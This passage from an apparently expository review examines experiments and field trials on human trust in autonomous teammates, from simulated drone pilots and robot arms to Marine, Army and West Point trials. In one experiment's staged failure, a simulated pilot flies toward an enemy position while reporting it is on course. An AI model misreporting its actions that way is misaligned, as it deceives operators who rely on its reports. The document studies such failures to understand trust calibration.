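Ten more received *calibration training*, which aimed to lower their expectations. Their slides described the pilot as "still in development" and prone to mistakes, and included advice to be persistent. During practice the pilot was slow to answer, and a researcher told them to resend the message because the pilot might be malfunctioning.

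The remaining ten received *coordination training*, with slides that encouraged them to share essential information. During practice, the pilot set an example by passing on its own information early and asking for anything missing after 20 seconds instead of 60.

All the teams then flew five 40-minute missions. The first went smoothly, and the researchers introduced two failures into each of the others. In one failure, the pilot kept asking for information that the team had already sent, and in another it used the wrong speed and altitude for a target. In a simulated cyberattack, it flew towards an enemy position while reporting that it was on course. Other failures affected the equipment, such as a screen that lost its flight data. After the first and last missions, participants rated how far they agreed with the statement "I trusted the pilot" on a five-point scale.

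The table compares each special kind of training with basic training. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the training had no effect.

| | Calibration training | Coordination training |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the pilot after the last mission | Higher (p = .002) | No clear difference (p = .164) |
| Overcoming the pilot's failures | No improvement | Better (p = .024) |
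| Overcoming equipment failures | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Efficiency in photographing targets | No clear difference (p = .173) | Better (p = .007) |
| Sharing information before anyone asks | No clear difference (p = .517) | Better (p = .030) |

The teams that had heard about the pilot's faults trusted it about as much after the last mission as after the first, but they performed no better than teams with basic training. The teams with coordination training handled the pilot's failures better, yet trusted it less afterward than the warned teams did (p = .049). Johnson and colleagues suggest that overcoming these failures depended on communication. A team could get past a misunderstanding only by sending the pilot accurate information until it understood, and teams with coordination training were used to sending information promptly.

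The researchers had instead predicted that calibration training would help with the pilot's failures and coordination training with equipment failures. This unpredicted result needs replication, especially because it rests on ten teams per group, each of which faced only three failures that were purely the pilot's.

The benefit may also not last. In *Training and Verbal Communications in Human-Autonomy Teaming under Degraded Conditions* (2020), an earlier paper on the same three kinds of training, Johnson and colleagues reported that the extra information sharing seemed to diminish over time. The 2021 analysis, which used a ratio of information sent to information requested, found no clear change in the gap between groups from mission to mission. The experiment took about seven hours, so it cannot show how much of the benefit would remain after a few weeks.

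### Steady trust and calibrated trust

Johnson and colleagues interpret the steadier ratings as showing that the warning calibrated people's trust. This is plausible because, in Sheridan's control loop, a failure that an operator expects should lower trust less than a surprise, and people who work with such a pilot usually lose trust. McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Role of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming*, found that trust in a similar simulated pilot fell over time in low-, medium- and high-performing teams.

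But a steady level of trust can still be wrong. By the last mission, all three groups had experienced the same failures. If their trust in the pilot still differed, at least some of them trusted it too much or too little, and the experiment gives no way to tell which.

In the experiment, the warned teams finished with higher trust than the unwarned teams. This is even more surprising under the simple counting model, in which a warning should lower an operator's starting trust. Suppose an unwarned navigator starts with counts of 8 successes and 2 failures, and a warned one starts with 6 and 4. Both then see the pilot succeed 20 times and fail 4 times. The unwarned navigator's trust is now 28/34, or 0.82, and the warned navigator's is 26/34, or 0.76. In this model, the gap shrinks with experience but never reverses.

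Perhaps the warned teams gave each failure less weight because they saw it as a known quirk they could work around by resending a message. That would be reasonable when the pilot kept asking for the same altitude, but not when a pilot flies towards the enemy and reports that it is on course. The warned teams may instead have judged the pilot by a lower standard, so that "I trusted the pilot" meant it had done well for a program still in development.

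The results of a longer questionnaire are consistent with the lower standard. The questionnaire had eight questions on the pilot's ability, benevolence and integrity, and the training had no significant effect on how the answers changed between the first and last missions (p = .214). So the warned teams may not have thought the pilot was any more competent. But the training's effect may have been about the same size on both questionnaires, and with so few teams it could easily have failed to reach significance on the longer one.

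Participants also had few ways to act on their trust. Only the pilot could steer the drone, so a team that distrusted it could either keep sending messages or give up. A better test of calibration would let the navigator take the controls and would record how often each group did so when the pilot was right and when it was wrong. Such a test matters for the trust priming that Webb and Hunt propose, because a warning that keeps trust steady could also keep people relying for too long on a robot that has turned out worse than the trainers thought.

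### Reading about an agent or flying with it

Calibration training combined a briefing with a staged malfunction, so either could have produced its effect. Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025), in *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, tested reading and practice separately. Each of their 60 participants, most of them keen video-game players, flew a simulated surveillance aircraft alongside a second one flown by a rule-based program. They had four minutes to identify as many targets as possible and the weapons carried by hostile ones. An aircraft had to fly within a weapon's range to identify it, which risked damage. The program's aircraft was tougher, so it made sense to give it the dangerous work.

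Twenty participants read a six-page document about how the program planned its route and made decisions, and what it did well or badly. Twenty others flew a practice round with it. The last twenty learned only how to give it commands. Everyone then flew four rounds. At any time, participants could leave the program in automatic mode, choose the area and kind of target it should concentrate on, or direct it by hand from point to point.

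All three groups spent over 70 percent of the time choosing the program's priorities. The rest of the time, the readers directed it by hand more than the other groups and used automatic mode less. People who had practised with the program used automatic mode more, especially in the first two rounds. Eight of them said in interviews that it worked well, compared with two people in the other groups. Six people who had not practised said they hesitated to use a mode they did not understand.

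If using automatic mode is a sign of reliance, one practice round increased reliance and six pages of accurate information reduced it. This does not mean that practice prepares people better. The people who had practised used automatic mode less in the later rounds, so some of their early reliance may have come from curiosity, or from overestimating the system until experience corrected them.

Both kinds of preparation led people to send the program after weapons sooner. The third group gradually adopted the same tactic without help, and by the last two rounds the groups played similarly. Preparation gave people a head start of about two rounds, or eight minutes, which could matter a great deal on a first mission but hardly matters for a system that a unit will use for years.

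The training did not lead to much higher scores. The averages were 1,287 points for the readers, 1,295 for those who had practised and 1,275 for those who had done neither. The largest gap, 20 points, is less than a tenth of a standard deviation.

The readers' scores varied less than the others' (a standard deviation of 140 points, against 253 with practice and 236 with neither), though this could be chance. Bowers and colleagues suggest that the document led many readers to leave all the dangerous work to the program. This was a safe way to earn about 1,300 points (600 for identifying every target and 700 for finishing undamaged). To score much higher, a team had to finish early, and the program could not identify all the weapons in time on its own. If so, reading about the program's strengths made people less likely to find a better strategy.

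Neither method gave people a thorough understanding of the program. On a three-question quiz about what it would do in particular situations, the readers and those who had practised each averaged just over 1.8 correct answers, compared with 1.5 for the third group, and the difference was not statistically significant. Eight readers said they needed a round or two before they could use the document. The people who had practised reported more effort and frustration than the others.

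Bowers and colleagues recommend combining a document with structured practice and time to experiment freely. This seems sensible, since the document explained how the program worked and practice made people willing to try it, but they did not test the combination. After the last round, participants completed a questionnaire about their trust in the program's competence and reliability. The paper reports no comparison of the groups' answers, so the experiment shows how preparation changed people's use of the program but not how it affected their trust.

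A briefing could also include a success rate. *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration* (Shaw, 2022), a report for the US Air Force, describes an experiment in which 161 students supervised four simulated drones that labelled vehicles as friendly or enemy. In some groups, one drone was right only 70 percent of the time while the other three were always right. Students who had no information about accuracy trusted all four drones about equally, another example of the pull-down effect. Students who knew each drone's accuracy in advance and got feedback after every decision trusted the less accurate drone less than the others, but their decisions were only slightly more accurate. Because these students had both the figures and the feedback, the experiment did not isolate the effect of the figures.

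Practice also usually involves lower stakes than the mission. In another experiment in Shaw's report, 30 people each defended a no-fly zone with an autonomous partner. The person and the partner controlled four drones each. Participants started with $50, and those who could lose $40 for a poor score intervened in the partner's area more often than those who could lose only $10. The group with more to lose let fewer enemies into the zone, but their scores were not significantly higher. A squad leader who has learned to leave the robot alone in exercises may start interfering when his Marines are in danger, even if he thinks the robot is just as good as before.

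### Swapping jobs with the robot

Teammates sometimes cross-train by doing each other's jobs. Nikolaidis and Shah (2013), in *Human-Robot Cross-Training*, tried this with a robot. The human's job was to place screws in three positions, and the robot's was to drill them. Some people like to have each screw drilled immediately, and others like to place all three first. The researchers asked each of the 36 participants for their preference, then started the robot with a plan that clearly differed from it.

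Participants trained with a virtual version of the robot. One group switched between placing screws and drilling, with the robot doing the other job. When the person placed screws, the robot updated its estimate of what the person would do next. When the person drilled, the robot used this as an example of how it should drill. The other group always placed screws, and rated each of the robot's actions as good, neutral or bad. Everyone then did the task with a real robot arm.

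People who had swapped jobs rated their agreement that the robot was trustworthy at 4.05 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.00 in the other group. They also seemed more at ease with it. Among the 20 participants who preferred to place one screw while the robot drilled the previous one, those who had swapped jobs waited 7.2 seconds for the robot, compared with 10.2 seconds for the others. Some people in the group that had rated the robot during training stood back while its arm was moving.

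One group ended up with a better robot than the other. After swapping jobs, the robot's plan matched 96 percent of the drilling actions that people wanted, compared with 75 percent after learning from ratings. People may have trusted the first robot more only because it did the job better, in which case swapping jobs did not affect their judgement. Researchers could test this by giving the trained robots to newcomers who like the same order of work. If the newcomers' trust in the two robots differs as much as the original participants' did, the robot's learning probably explains the result. If the newcomers trust both robots equally, swapping jobs must have changed the people.

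Role-swapping also requires that each partner be able to do the other's job. A Marine can steer a search robot through a building and see how little its camera shows, but the robot could not take his place in the fire team.

### Users who shape the machine

In *Dancing With Algorithms* (Gutzwiller and Reeder, 2021), users chose among machine-learned behaviours that unmanned vehicles could use to search an area. They trusted the behaviours more when they had helped to select them. Better performance cannot explain this, because those behaviours performed almost as well as the ones the program had developed alone.

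The remaining explanations are predictability and the IKEA effect. Participants could tell the behaviours they had guided from the others, which suggests that they had learned something about them. This kind of knowledge can be useful. A drone operator who recognises a search pattern and knows that it tends to skip the edges of a field knows where to look again. But people can also recognise something because they helped make it, and that does not mean it works well.

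A later experiment gives more reason to worry about the IKEA effect. In *Positive Interactions With Intelligent Technology Through Psychological Ownership*, Dalangin, Gordon and Roy (2024) asked people to train an AI to play Tetris by giving it input on each trial. Trust rose more among people who were more satisfied during the training, but the rise was not correlated with how well the finished AI played. The link with satisfaction is only a correlation, and cheerful people may report more of both. Still, a squad that enjoys training its robot could come to trust a bad one, which makes the Marine experiment by Yurkovich and colleagues especially interesting.

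### Agreeing on roles and goals

Trust can also rise without users changing the machine or seeing it perform. In each of two experiments reported by Shaw, 60 people played a naval game in which they defended ships from missiles. Half had a human partner, and half had a partner they believed was autonomous. In one experiment, the researchers told some participants that the partner was a teammate and others that it was a tool they could direct or bypass. People who thought of the partner as a teammate reported more trust, but they scored no higher.

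In the other experiment, some participants prepared by agreeing on roles and goals with the partner, while the rest played a cooperative version of Tetris with it. The first group reported more trust and scored higher. Both groups had cooperated with the partner beforehand, so time spent together cannot explain the difference.

Planning probably explains much of the improvement in scores, because a player who knows which missiles are his will waste fewer shots, whatever he thinks of his partner. It is less clear whether the rise in trust was justified. Agreeing on roles did not make the partner more capable, but it may have made its actions easier to predict, which is a sound reason to trust it more. A squad can easily decide in advance which rooms the robot will search and which the Marines will search, and doing so is likely to help. Calling the robot a teammate is even easier, but on this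 evidence it would raise trust without improving the search.

### When the software changes after training

An update that improves a system's average performance can make it worse for the people who know it best. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, tested this with online workers who had to decide whether objects on an assembly line were defective. An AI called Marvin gave them advice that was right 80 percent of the time. Workers earned 4 cents if they accepted right advice and lost 16 cents if they accepted wrong advice. They could instead have a computer work out the answer, which was always right but earned them nothing.

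The researchers chose the right answers at random so that nobody could learn to spot defects. But workers could learn when to distrust Marvin, because its errors followed a pattern. For example, it might be wrong about every blue square and right about everything else.

Halfway through the 150 objects, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85 percent. For some workers, the update only removed errors, so Marvin might now be wrong only about *small* blue squares. These workers did better than before. For others, the update also introduced errors on objects Marvin used to get right. These workers did worse than those who received no update, because they had to learn a new pattern.

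Under these payments, an outdated mental model can cost a worker most of his profit. A worker who knows the old pattern accepts Marvin's advice on 80 of every 100 objects, all of it right, and earns $3.20. If he does not notice the update, and all 15 of Marvin's new errors are on objects where he still accepts its advice, he accepts 65 right answers and 15 wrong ones. He earns $2.60 and loses $2.40, so his profit falls to 20 cents even though Marvin has improved.

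If an operator keeps only one pair of counts for successes and failures, halving them after an update would make his trust respond faster but would not solve this problem. The worker could know that Marvin is now right exactly 85 percent of the time and still lose money, because he no longer knows which advice to check. Similarly, if an update let a squad leader's robot find people behind closed doors but caused it to miss people under blankets in open rooms, his Marines would search the closed rooms carefully and enter the open ones with little caution.

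Bansal and colleagues measure how far an update preserves what users have learned:

compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version got right

A compatibility score of 1 means that the update introduced no new errors. To see how common new errors are, the researchers trained simple models to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and loan defaults, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The new model was always better overall, but compatibility ranged from only 0.40 to 0.76. At 0.40, the new model got 60 percent of the cases wrong that the old one had got right. Most updates are smaller than a 25-fold increase in data, so these scores may exaggerate the problem.

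Developers can reduce it by changing how they retrain the model. Training normally minimises a "loss", a number that is larger when the model makes worse predictions. Bansal and colleagues add a penalty:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on the cases the old version got right

A larger λ penalizes new errors more heavily, so the model tends to make fewer of them. In tests, developers could often make an update somewhat more compatible with little loss of accuracy, but high compatibility could reduce accuracy considerably. An army might accept a slightly less accurate robot if its squads already know where the robot fails. The trade is worse for a unit about to receive its first robot, because the unit has nothing to unlearn.

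People may find it easier to adjust their overall trust than to learn a new pattern of errors. In *How does variation in AI performance affect trust in AI-infused systems* (2024), 27 people gave spoken commands to a simulated car assistant, again controlled by a hidden person. They gave ten commands to each of three versions, and were told before the second and third that the system had been upgraded. Each version was right 50, 70 or 90 percent of the time. People trusted the current version more when it performed better, and experience with the first version had no detectable effect on trust in the third.

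This result is more encouraging than that of Rittenberg and colleagues, whose participants kept losing trust in an aid as it improved. Unlike those participants, the car users knew about the upgrades and could tell at once whether the window had opened. Either difference might explain why they were more willing to judge each version afresh. But playing the wrong song does much less harm than missing a gunman. The car experiment also had only one person for each of its 27 possible sequences of accuracy, so it could easily have missed a lasting effect of the first version.

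Telling Marines that their squad's robot has new software may therefore be enough to make them reconsider how good it is, but they also need to know which of its errors are new. A written list would be a start, though the spacecraft experiment suggests that they should also see the robot make those errors during practice, since most of the students who had only heard a warning missed the first real failure.

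## Field trials with soldiers, Marines and aircrew

In February 2020, Yurkovich and colleagues had 40 infantry Marines act as squad leaders on a training range at Camp Lejeune, North Carolina. Each Marine practised with a robot in a video game, did another task while a real robot searched a building, and then said whether he was ready to send in a fire team. Trials like this one use participants who may have to rely on such machines in a war, instead of students. But weather, schedules and broken equipment give researchers less control than they have in a laboratory, and most field trials have no comparison group.

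### Marines who "trained" their robot

The Marines held ranks from lance corporal to sergeant, and 37 of them were in the last week of an advanced infantry course. They first counted red blocks on a screen in 70 timed rounds. This task represented a squad leader's other work, such as coordinating with neighbouring units, and the researchers used it to measure each man's normal speed.

All 40 Marines then steered a simulated robot through the same lessons in moving along hallways, entering and searching rooms, inspecting suspicious objects and crossing courtyards. Nineteen read in the game that they were teaching the robot, and saw a diagram of a neural network change after each repetition. The other 21 read that they were learning what the robot could do, and the researchers told them that its autonomous mode was the best in Silicon Valley.

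Each Marine then chose whether to steer the real robot himself or let it search on its own. He counted blocks again while the robot crossed a courtyard and went through the building. A second screen showed the robot's camera view, and eye-tracking glasses recorded where he looked. Afterwards he filled in Jian and colleagues' twelve-statement trust questionnaire.

Much of this was staged. The robot had no autonomous mode, so a hidden researcher drove it by remote control. The game recorded nothing, so this researcher sat in the room while the first group played, posing as the game's creator, and noted four of each man's habits: how fast he crossed the courtyard, whether he inspected a box, whether he peeked into rooms before entering, and what route he took. A colleague pretended to load the training data into the real robot, and the driver then copied those habits. Participants could not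 steer the real robot either. When a Marine asked to, the researchers tried to connect a controller, told him that the previous participant had dropped it, and asked him to use autonomous mode instead. They explained all this at the end and asked for his consent again.

Because of the deception, the researchers did not have to build a robot that could learn. The two groups' robots also differed only in a few habits, which avoided the problem in Nikolaidis and Shah's cross-training experiment, where one group ended up with a better robot.

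| | "Trained" the robot (19 Marines) | Learned about an off-the-shelf robot (21 Marines) | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose autonomous mode | 12 (63%) | 9 (43%) | .167 |
| Average trust score out of 7 | 4.79 | 4.96 | .746 |
| Average time in the game | 1,150 seconds | 898 seconds | .029 |

The p-values are one-sided, so they count only differences in the direction the researchers predicted. More of the Marines who thought they had trained the robot chose to let it work alone, but chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in six. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 50 percentage points in the same direction to 10 points in the opposite direction.

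The "trainers" gave the robot slightly lower trust scores than the other group did, contrary to the prediction, but the data are compatible with a difference anywhere from about 0.7 points lower to 0.3 points higher. Both groups glanced at the robot's screen about 37 times on average, and their block-counting performance did not differ significantly. The experiment therefore did not reproduce the laboratory finding that people trust behaviours more when they have helped to select them, but it does not rule out a modest effect of this kind.

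### The sample, the effect size and the missing comparison

Yurkovich and colleagues largely attribute the lack of clear results to the small sample. They had planned for 50 Marines but tested 40, after losing two days to a snowstorm and the course's timetable. The missing ten probably mattered less than this suggests. With 50 Marines, the experiment would have had the planned 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.72 standard deviations. With 40, the chance was still just over 70 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of confirming a gap in choices as large as the one they saw, they would have needed about 90 Marines in each group, so the full 50 would not have settled that question either.

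The only significant result was that the "trainers" spent longer on the same lessons, about 19 minutes compared with 15. Both the paper and the thesis it comes from report an effect size of d = 3.017. A d of 3 would mean the two groups barely overlapped, which is hard to believe for a change of wording in a video game.

The figure is a mistake. The "standard deviations" behind it, which Yurkovich and colleagues print as 94.7 and 70.6 seconds, must be standard errors, which measure the uncertainty in an average and are much smaller. One can check this from the t statistic, which is the difference between the averages divided by its standard error. Treating the printed figures as standard errors gives

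t = (1,150 − 898) / √(94.7² + 70.6²) ≈ 2.1

which is close to the reported 2.05. If they were standard deviations for groups of about 20, t would be more than 9.

The corrected d is about 0.7 if the comparison included all 40 Marines. The reported degrees of freedom, which depend on the sample size, suggest that it included only about 19, in which case d is about 1. Either would be a substantial effect, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks, because a two-sided test would give a p-value of about .06. The Marines may also have taken longer over the lessons because they took teaching seriously, so the extra time doesn't show that they trusted the result.

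The spreads printed for the trust scores, 0.181 and 0.172, are also standard errors, but here the reported effect size of 0.211 is about right. According to the thesis, the researchers reversed the five distrust items by subtracting each answer from 7, when they should have used 8. If they did subtract from 7, both averages are about 0.4 points too low to compare with other studies, but the difference between them is unaffected.

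For the question of joint training, the experiment's main limitation is that both groups practised in the game, for a similar purpose and with the same simulated robot. It therefore compares two stories about practice and cannot show whether practice is better than no practice. A larger sample would not fix this. Nobody measured trust before the game either, though doing so might have shown whether it rose or fell in both groups.

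The comparison between the two stories also had problems. One group heard that it had trained the robot, and the other heard that the robot was the best in the industry. If both claims raised trust equally, the scores would look the same. Also, 19 of the 40 Marines asked for remote control and did not get it, including more than half of the second group. Their trust averaged 4.69, compared with 5.04 for those who had chosen autonomous mode. The difference could be due to chance, or perhaps they trusted the robot less to begin with, or the story of the dropped controller made the equipment seem unreliable.

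The researchers asked each Marine whether he was ready to send the fire team, which was the most interesting decision in the experiment, but they used his answer to end the trial and not to measure reliance. They asked once he had finished counting blocks, wherever the robot was at the time, and a wrong answer would have had no consequences for anyone. Yurkovich and colleagues recognise that trust requires vulnerability, and they suggest adding a competition or a penalty for a bad search. They also suggest that, before the live task, Marines watch a recording of what the robot has "learned". The "trainers" had never seen their robot act on its own, so some of their 37 glances may have been curiosity about how it was doing.

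### Trained crews who kept the controls

Soldiers in the US Army's 2020 trial at Fort Carson, Colorado, had much more practice with their machines. Twelve soldiers from one platoon controlled armed robotic vehicles from inside a crewed armoured vehicle. They trained first in simulation and then on the real vehicles, before firing live ammunition at targets on a gunnery range.

Brewer and colleagues report that the soldiers still did many tasks by hand and were slow to adopt the new technology, "even with substantial training on the systems". Drivers of the robotic vehicles rated them an average of 1.57 out of 7 for trustworthiness, and gunners rated them 3.50. Both groups' average ratings for intelligence, safety and autonomous ability were also below the neutral score of 4. On a separate scale from 0 to 100, the drivers' trust in the camera systems averaged 26, compared with 43 to 53 for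 the other three positions.

The soldiers may have learned what the vehicles were like, so this result does not necessarily mean that joint training failed. In discussions after the exercises, they described safety worries and faults that the system did not explain. The displays had technical problems, and for safety reasons the vehicle could travel only at a limited speed in autonomous mode. A driver who has watched a prototype malfunction for days has good reason to give it a low rating. Drivers may also take the controls to reach a firing position quickly, even if they think the software drives well.

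The paper does not show whether the soldiers' trust was calibrated, because it does not compare their ratings with how often the autonomy worked. The gunnery scores cannot show this either, because they measure the combined performance of soldiers and machines, and the soldiers were doing much of the work. A crew needs at least 70 points out of 100 to pass an engagement. Of the engagements listed, the least experienced crew passed only three of seven, while the other three crews together passed 20 of 21.

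One result suggests that trust can spread through a crew. The gunners rated the vehicle's autonomous ability at only 2.00, although they did not use its self-driving mode. Brewer and colleagues think the drivers may have influenced them. This is plausible, since the gunners sat in the same vehicle as the drivers, who were dealing with the faults. But it remains a guess, because there were only a handful of people in each position.

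### Cadets who trusted more and shot worse

Schaefer, Brewer and colleagues (2020), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, report a study from an earlier programme, Wingman. Pairs of West Point cadets operated an armed robotic vehicle on a virtual gunnery range, in a simulator that ran the real vehicle's software. One cadet drove and the other handled the weapon, with a retired Army master gunner as their commander. The cadets got five minutes of instruction and a practice run, then completed two exercises of five engagements each. Army crews normally train for six months before such a test.

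| | Fort Carson | Wingman simulation |
|---|---|---|
| People in the results | 12 soldiers | 24 cadets |
| Setting | Real vehicles and live ammunition | Simulator |
| Preparation | Simulation, then field training | Five minutes of instruction and a practice run |
| Engagements passed | 23 of 28 | 58 of 120 |
| Ratings out of 7 | Trustworthiness of the vehicle: 1.57 (drivers), 3.50 (gunners) | Trust in the weapon's autonomy: 4.63 (drivers), 4.42 (gunners) |

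The cadets' other average ratings, including trust in the self-driving software, were between 5.3 and 5.8. They passed fewer than half of their engagements but reported more trust than soldiers who passed more than four fifths of theirs. The questions and vehicles were not identical, so the exact gaps mean little, but the contrast suggests that a crew's success should not be used as a measure of its trust in the machine.

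The setting probably explains much of the difference. Nobody could get hurt in the simulator, and the cadets had no long experience of breakdowns. The researchers also excluded some pairs from the results because of technical difficulties. This is normal in a simulator study, but technical difficulties were among the main reasons for distrust at Fort Carson, so the remaining cadets were more likely to have seen the software work properly.

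This experiment measured the same people repeatedly, unlike the Marine experiment. Between the practice run and the end of the second exercise, the cadets' confidence in their own ability to operate the system rose by 1.64 points out of 7, and their confidence in the team's use of the self-driving software rose by 1.42. Their trust ratings did not change significantly between the two exercises. So an hour of practice seems to have made them more confident in themselves without clearly changing their trust in the vehicle. The experiment had no group without practice, and the exercises always came in the same order, with targets visible for 100 seconds in the first and 50 in the second.

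Among the twelve crews, those that hit their targets faster in the second exercise also tended to trust the weapon's autonomy more (the correlation between time and trust was −0.63). Schaefer and colleagues infer that using the system effectively was a main source of trust. Trust could also have made crews faster, because a gunner who doubts the aiming software will take time to check it.

The researchers described the study as exploratory, meant to find useful ways to measure trust. A U.S. Army news release made a stronger claim, that crew members and artificial agents "demonstrated trust and cohesion while working together". The study measured cadets' trust in the software, but not any trust on the software's part.

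### A robot dog with a two-minute introduction

Many soldiers will first encounter a robot with even less preparation. In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Heidi Segars and Ericka Rovira describe a study in which researchers brought Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot, to the cadets' summer field training. About three quarters of the 357 cadets in the study had never used a robot in training. The researchers had only a couple of minutes to explain what Spot could do, and they avoided telling the cadets how to use it.

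Cadets could use ordinary speech to give Spot orders, such as to hide behind a tree. A researcher then steered the robot by remote control as if it had understood. This let the team study reactions to an autonomous teammate without relying on software that might fail during a graded exercise.

Some platoons had to raid a group of buildings. A few left Spot behind, and others took it only as a backup, but many eventually sent it ahead to scout, climb stairs and check rooms. It walked through an area with a simulated trip mine that would otherwise have caused a casualty. Most cadets on the raid did not trust it enough to use it until near the end.

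The opposite happened in other platoons, which had to hike through dense woods to attack an enemy vehicle. Several cadets were enthusiastic about Spot at first, but abandoned it after finding that it was noisy enough to give away their position, clumsy in the undergrowth and slower than they were.

After similar introductions, the same robot seemed competent in one task and useless in the other. This fits Lee and See's view that trust should be specific to particular functions. The two-minute briefing also left out what the second group needed to know, which they would have learned from an hour's walk in the woods with Spot before the mission. However, Segars and Rovira rely mostly on quotations and do not count how many platoons responded in each way. Spot's noise and slowness were also good reasons to leave it behind, regardless of how reliable anyone thought it was.

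The hidden operator was a trained researcher, who could understand almost any spoken order and knew where Spot was likely to fall over. Cadets who came to rely on the robot were therefore partly relying on the researcher. If the Army later gave them a Spot that had to interpret orders by itself, their experience could lead them to trust it too much.

Fifty-five cadets from the squads that had used the robot completed questionnaires. Trust was higher among cadets who saw Spot as more intelligent (a correlation of 0.36) and safer (0.32). It was most strongly related to how likeable they found the robot (0.50), and had no clear relationship with how human or how alive it seemed. Perceived intelligence, which is close to perceived competence, accounted for about 13 percent of the variation in trust. This is some evidence that competence matters to trust in the field as well as the laboratory.

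These correlations may be misleading because the cadets answered all the questions at the same time, so someone who had enjoyed the exercise could have given high marks throughout. With 55 people, the difference between 0.50 and 0.36 could easily be due to chance. Cadets whose platoons had ignored the robot did not fill in the forms, though they might have had the most to say about why they did not trust it.

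Most members of a squad would never control Spot themselves, so their trust in it may depend on the person who does. *The Influence of Operator Trust on Human-Robot Interaction Within Teams* (2024), an analysis from a larger study of Spot in military training, found that people who trusted Spot's operator more also trusted and relied on the robot more, and were more willing to use it again. This fits the suspicion that drivers influenced gunners at Fort Carson. It also gives some support to Roff and Danks's idea of a liaison officer who gets to know the system on behalf of a unit.

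But a correlation cannot show that trust in the operator came first. A cadet who was impressed by the robot might have credited its operator, and some people are more trusting in general. Even if trust does pass from operator to team, the team's trust will be only as well calibrated as the operator's. A popular sergeant who trusts his robot too much could mislead a whole squad, so realistic practice is most important for the person the others will copy.

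### Test pilots and the changing need for trust

The crews studied in *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) knew their machine far better than the cadets knew Spot. Ribbit, a Toronto company, fitted a small two-seat aeroplane with software that can taxi, take off, cruise and land, while a pilot on board or on the ground stands ready to take over. From 2021 to 2023 the company collected about 200 hours of data with the aircraft in motion. The crews flew every test in simulation before flying it in the aircraft.

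Wang and colleagues distinguish a person's trust from a threshold, the amount of trust the situation requires. If the threshold rises above the pilot's trust, the pilot takes control. This is close to Webb and Hunt's idea of sufficient trust, and the flights show how that idea could work from minute to minute.

The threshold was low during taxiing because little could go wrong. Pilots still sometimes took over, because the software accelerated and braked more gently than they would have and they got impatient. The engineers judged the software's competence against its design, which it met, while the pilots judged it against their own taxiing and found it slow.

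During take-off, the trust threshold for leaving the software in control rose with speed, and a cockpit camera showed the pilot's hand hovering over the switch that disengages the software. A sudden dip of the nose just after lift-off made pilots distrust the system even when the movement was safe. In cruise, trust slowly grew as the software held course more precisely than the pilot and gave a smoother ride. The threshold was highest during landing, so a pilot could intervene more often on the approach than in cruise without having lost any trust in the software.

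One exception came during flights in which the aircraft had to rock back and forth so that engineers could measure its stability. Pilots accepted larger and faster movements when they were flying than when the software was, although they knew the software had finer control. Practice and knowledge had not removed the discomfort of being thrown around by something else. This was undertrust by the definition that compares a system with the operator's own ability.

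The evidence behind these accounts is thin, however. Nobody recorded trust during the flights. Three engineers and two pilots later watched the videos, looked at the flight data and drew curves of how much they had trusted the software, from 0 to 1, based on signs such as when the pilot had taken over and where his hands were. If a takeover counts as evidence that trust fell below the threshold, the curves cannot also explain the takeover. Several members of the research team also work for Ribbit. Engineers were adjusting the software during the test campaign, so some of the growth in trust may reflect improvements to the software rather than greater familiarity with it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they inferred trust afterwards, and propose repeating specific manoeuvres under controlled conditions.

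### Do demonstrations measure trust?

All of these studies tried, however imperfectly, to learn about trust, but armies more often put soldiers and new machines together to find out whether the machines are useful. From 17 to 28 August 2026, the US Army's 20th Engineer Brigade ran Project Sandhills 2.0 at Fort Bragg, North Carolina. It aimed to keep soldiers from having to open a path through mines and obstacles under fire, which is some of the most dangerous work in a ground attack.

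*XVIII Airborne Corps Tests Emerging Autonomous Attritable Systems for Today's Battlefield* (Allums, 2026), the Army's own account, describes soldiers planning digital routes and sending self-driving trucks along them to breach obstacles. "Attritable" means cheap enough to lose. The trucks were converted Ford F-250 pickups, according to Axios's *At Fort Bragg, a jam session for a "new era of warfare"* (2026). One carried a shotgun turret that shot down two flying targets, and another placed an explosive line charge. Soldiers also flew small drones out of a shipping container, and a company's software searched aerial images for mines.

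Soldiers and manufacturers worked side by side, so this was joint training in a loose sense. It may even have come close to what Wood recommends, with users present while developers are still changing the system. Oliverio (2026) reports in *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* that the participants collected feedback to guide future equipment.

None of the three accounts mentions a measure of trust, how long the soldiers practised, how often the machines failed or how often soldiers overruled them. The Army may have collected such data without publishing it. The public record on Sandhills shows that soldiers could operate the machines on a range with the manufacturers standing next to them, but it is little evidence of whether a platoon would, or should, send the same truck into a minefield on its own.

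The omission is understandable because the organisers were in a hurry. Colonel Tom Monaghan, who directs the Joint Innovation Outpost, told reporters, "Something that's good enough 100% tomorrow isn't good if we're leaving today." But measuring trust need not slow an exercise much, and Mezzacappa and colleagues fitted their repeated surveys into several other Army events.

The Fort Bragg turret could provide better evidence than a survey. Allums notes that a human has to authorise its fire, so a log could record each request to fire, whether the soldier approved it, and whether the target was a hostile drone. If the organisers added some harmless drones, they could see whether soldiers approved the right shots and refused the wrong ones, and whether they improved over the two weeks. They would also have to vary the time available, since a soldier with two seconds to decide may approve everything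 because he has no chance to check.

In July 2026 the Army chose four companies to build prototypes for breaching minefields by remote and autonomous control, and Oliverio reports that an assessment is due in early 2027. If half the soldiers in that assessment trained with the prototypes beforehand and the other half got only a briefing, the Army would have the comparison that the Marine experiment lacked.

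## Evidence from systems already in service

The minefield prototypes have no combat record yet, but pilots and missile crews have relied on highly automated systems for decades, with lives at stake. Their experience shows how trust can develop outside an experiment and what can happen when it is misplaced. It does not show how often trust goes wrong, because investigators study crashes and mistaken shootings much more closely than routine use. Armed forces also tend to change training, software and staffing at the same time, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of training.

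### A system that takes the controls

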